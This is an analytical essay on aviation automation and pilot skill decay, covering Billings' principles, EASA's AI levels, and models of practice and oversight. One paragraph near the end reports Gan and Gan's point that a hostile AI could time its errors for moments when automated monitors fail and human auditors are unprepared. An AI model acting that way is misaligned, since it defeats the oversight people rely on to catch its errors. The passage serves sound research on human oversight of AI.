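Billings (1991) recommends in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA report, that designers try to simplify a task before deciding whether to automate it. They should automate it if they cannot simplify it enough, or if it leaves too little time for a person to do it well.

Billings bases his principles for the remaining automation on the premise that the pilot bears final responsibility for the flight. The pilot must therefore be in command, which requires an active role, either controlling the aircraft or directing the people and machines that do. To play that role, the pilot needs information about what the automation is doing. The pilot must also be able to monitor the automation, so it must behave predictably enough for the pilot to notice when something is abnormal.

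A further principle is that the automation should monitor the pilot, because people fail too. Another is that the pilot should know what the automation is set to do, and the automation should have information about what the pilot intends. Neither the first officer nor the autopilot had this information at Nagoya, where they worked against each other.

The principles explain many of the accidents in earlier sections, but they do not specify how much to automate. Billings counts directing the automation as involvement, so a pilot could satisfy the principles for years without steering the aircraft. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of an FAA design standard, later turned similar ideas into a stricter rule. It allows designers to automate a function only if this improves performance without reducing human involvement. Read literally, the rule would forbid the autopilot, which improves performance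 by relieving the pilot of steering.

Billings gave two reasons for keeping a person aboard. The first was that people can reason under uncertainty and cope with failures that no designer foresaw, whereas computers could do so only in narrow, well-understood domains. That was a judgement about the computers of 1991, and designers need to test it again as software improves. The second was that the law makes the pilot responsible, which will remain true until legislators change the law.

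### Automation that adapts to the pilot

A pilot's workload varies greatly during a flight, so a fixed level of automation will sometimes be too high or too low. Adaptive automation takes over tasks when the pilot is busy and hands them back when the pilot has time to practice them. In a quiet descent, it might leave the steering to the pilot. If a controller then changed the runway, the automation would take over the steering while the pilot prepared the new approach.

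The system would need some measure of workload, such as the number of unfinished tasks, errors in speed or altitude, or the pilot's heart rate. Any of these can be misleading; for example, a pilot who is confused and doing nothing may look the same as one who is relaxed.

Every transfer of control can also cause confusion about who controls what. On Asiana 214, neither the captain nor the autothrottle was controlling the speed. Automation that changes its own share of the work would make such gaps more likely unless it announced each change clearly. It would also be harder to reconcile with Billings's demand for predictability. Pilots can avoid this problem by choosing the level of automation themselves, as they do now when they disconnect the autopilot, but this gives a busy pilot one more decision to make.

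Another approach is to reverse the usual roles, so that the pilot does the work while the automation monitors and steps in when needed. University of Illinois' *Designing Human-Centered Automation and Cockpit Displays to Enhance Pilot Situation Awareness* describes a prototype that works this way. The pilot stays in practice, and the computer does the constant monitoring, which people do badly. Envelope protection and Auto GCAS already take this approach for a few specific dangers.

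Reversing the roles for a whole flight would be difficult. Hand flying for ten hours is tiring, and airspace rules require an autopilot at cruising altitude. The software would also have to distinguish a mistake from a justified deviation from the plan. A monitor that treated any descent away from a runway as an error would have flagged the landing on the Hudson. Reversed roles are therefore most promising on departures and arrivals, and for dangers with a clear physical definition, such as low speed or rising ground.

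### Europe's levels for artificial intelligence

EASA has its own scale for systems that use artificial intelligence, such as software that learns from data. The scale does not include ordinary autopilots. The second edition of EASA's guidance, published on 6 March 2024 according to Waller in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, covers the first two levels in detail. A proposed third edition explores Level 3. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrations and do not come from EASA.

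| Level | What the system does | A diversion at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1: assistance | Enhances what a person can do | The system suggests airports and the pilot chooses |
| 2: human-AI teaming | Makes decisions automatically under human oversight | The system chooses an airport and turns towards it while the pilot supervises |
| 3: advanced automation | Operates with the person at a distance or absent | The system chooses an airport and lands with no pilot involved |

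EASA also subdivides the levels. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Level 1A provides general assistance and Level 1B helps a person make decisions. A secondary account, an unsigned online essay by mefby, describes a scale that starts at Level 0, for low automation.

The scale sorts systems mainly by how much a person still decides, so it is less useful than the four stages for showing which part of a task the computer performs. Its advantage is that a regulator can attach requirements to each level, as EASA has begun to do. According to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), EASA's first proposed rules on AI, published in November 2025, cover Levels 1 and 2, and a second proposal planned for 2026 would apply them to particular areas of aviation. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports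 that EASA was still moving towards those specific requirements in September 2026.

In a 2026 paper for an ICAO regional meeting, EASA wrote that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". It wants evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain, the conditions its makers designed it for. Edge cases often fall outside those conditions. A Level 2 system then depends on its human supervisor, so the evidence is incomplete unless it also shows that the supervisor can still do the job.

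### A break-even point for practice

Once an airline knows which skills its pilots may need, it has to decide how much practice to give them. In the inequality from the first section, a limit on automation makes flying safer only if *r* × *d* is greater than *c*. Suppose the limit is a policy of flying a share *f* of flights by hand, and hand flying adds an accident risk *h* to each of those flights. The added risk averaged over all flights, *c*, is then *f* × *h*, so the policy pays only if:

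*h* < (*r* × *d*) / *f*

In an invented example, edge cases that need a pilot occur once in 100,000 flights. Pilots recover from 90 percent of them without practice and 95 percent with it. They practice by flying one flight in ten by hand.

In a million flights there will be ten edge cases. Practice reduces the average number that end in an accident from one to 0.5. Pilots fly 100,000 of the million flights by hand for practice, so the policy reduces accidents overall if hand flying adds fewer than 0.5 accidents across those 100,000 flights, or 5 per million hand-flown flights.

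The break-even point moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Assumptions (all invented) | Most accidents that hand flying can add, per million hand-flown flights |
|---|---|
| As above | 5 |
| Edge cases are ten times rarer | 0.5 |
| Simulator sessions alone already raise recovery to 94 percent | 1 |
| Pilots fly one flight in five by hand, and recovery is still 95 percent | 2.5 |

The original numbers favour hand flying. They imply that edge cases would cause one accident per million flights if pilots did not practise. If airliners have a fatal accident from any cause only once in five million flights, edge cases can account for at most 0.2 fatal accidents per million. If practice halved that figure, it would prevent 0.1 fatal accidents per million flights, and the break-even point would fall from 5 to 1.

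Looking only at the average benefit of practice can also obscure the point at which more practice stops being worthwhile. Suppose that hand flying the first 5 percent of flights raises recovery from 90 to 94 percent, and hand flying the next 5 percent raises it only to 95. The first step prevents more accidents than it causes if hand flying adds fewer than 8 accidents per million hand-flown flights, but the second does so only if it adds fewer than 2. If hand flying adds 3, then flying 10 percent of flights by hand is better than flying none, but flying 5 percent is better still.

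Airlines would need data from a very large number of flights to know whether the accident rate of hand-flown flights is below a given threshold. To show with 95 percent confidence that it is below 5 per million, they would need about 600,000 hand-flown flights without an accident. To show that it is below 0.5 per million, they would need about six million. As edge cases become rarer, the argument for hand flying on passenger flights becomes weaker and harder to test. Comparing smaller errors, such as unstable approaches, would be quicker, but airlines would then have to estimate how often those errors lead to accidents.

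### Why better automation can leave less skill

By this calculation, an airline's pilots should practise less as its automation improves, and they will then be less prepared for any edge case they meet. Gan and Gan analyse a related problem with a mathematical model of an organisation in which staff and an automated checker both look for errors in the same work.

The staff lose 15 percent of their skill each period unless the organisation pays for practice or training. The organisation chooses how much to spend by minimising the sum of that cost and the expected harm from errors that nobody catches. Its managers foresee that skills will fade, so the result does not depend on complacency.

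In the model, evidence from people and from the checker adds up. Let *K* be the staff's skill and *G* the quality of the checker, and let 0.25 stand for what untrained people could detect. If the organisation tolerates false alarms on 5 percent of sound work, the share of errors it detects is:

Φ(√(0.25 + *K* + *G*) − 1.645)

Here Φ converts a score on the standard bell curve into the proportion below it. When the checker fails, *G* drops to zero.

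With a weak checker (*G* = 2.25), staff with no special skill would detect about 47 percent of errors. The organisation finds it worthwhile to maintain a skill of 5.12, which raises detection to 86.8 percent. With a strong checker (*G* = 16), unskilled staff would detect 99.1 percent. More skill would improve detection only slightly, so the organisation maintains a skill of only 0.48 and detects 99.3 percent. The table shows what happens when each checker fails after working for a long time.

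| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strong checker starts retraining at once and nearly catches up within ten periods. A company that reviews software might be able to wait that long, but for pilots the detection rate at the moment of failure is what matters, because a crew whose automation fails on approach has no time to retrain.

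These percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for any real organisation. In the example, the checker is out of action a fifth of the time, far more often than an airliner's automation. Errors occur at the same rate whether or not it is working, and the staff know at once when it has failed, unlike the crew of Asiana 214, who did not know.

The model also assumes that human skill contributes while the checker is working. This is true of monitoring, where a pilot who understands the fuel system can catch errors that a computer misses, but not of steering. While the autopilot steers, the pilot's steering skill adds nothing, so a more accurate autopilot does not reduce the value of that skill. Gan and Gan acknowledge that their mechanism disappears if people matter only when the automation fails. For hand flying, the incentive to let skill decline comes instead from failures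 becoming rarer, as in the break-even example.

Both concerns also apply to people who oversee AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of AI agents weakens the thinking skills needed to supervise them. Gan and Gan point out that a hostile AI system could time its errors for when an automated monitor fails and human auditors are least prepared. They add that the evidence from aviation and medicine does not establish that human oversight of AI will decline in the same way.

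### An average or a guaranteed minimum

Over a long period, including the failures, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weak checker. During failures it misses 41.3 percent, compared with 23.0 percent. The organisation with the strong checker is therefore safer if the aim is to minimise the expected loss, which is its own standard. The one with the weak checker is safer if the aim is to guarantee a minimum ability whenever the automation fails.

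Guaranteeing enough skill to detect at least half of all errors at the moment of failure need not be expensive, according to Gan and Gan's calculations. With the weak and intermediate checkers it adds no cost, because the organisation already keeps that much skill. With the strong checker it raises the cost per period by about 15 percent, from 0.70 to 0.81 in the model's units. That is still less than the intermediate checker's 1.20, so the organisation does best to use the strong checker and spend part of the saving on skill.

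The break-even calculation depends on how often edge cases occur, which no one has measured. An airline can set a minimum skill level without knowing that number. For example, it could require that every pilot be able, on any working day, to fly an approach within licence limits without the autopilot or flight director.

Someone still has to decide how high to set the minimum, and a demanding one may cost a lot to prepare pilots for an event that rarely happens. In the model, detecting 90 percent of errors without the checker takes 3.4 times as much skill as detecting half. An airline can still choose how its pilots reach the minimum, so it can use simulators for as much of the practice as they can effectively provide.

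Pilots also have to stay at or above the minimum skill level until their next training session. If a skill fades by 10 percent a month and sessions are three months apart, a pilot has to finish each session with at least 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times the minimum. A pilot who only just passes will fall below the minimum within weeks.

American nuclear plants combine a minimum amount of practice with regular tests. Gan and Gan report that reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep their active status. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume, and every operator takes an annual operating test. Airline pilots also have a minimum number of take-offs and landings and regular simulator checks, but they can meet that minimum with the autopilot on for most of each flight. A rule closer to the nuclear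 one would count approaches flown without the flight director, in a simulator or in service. It would also test how pilots handle unexpected failures and let those who fall short requalify under supervision.
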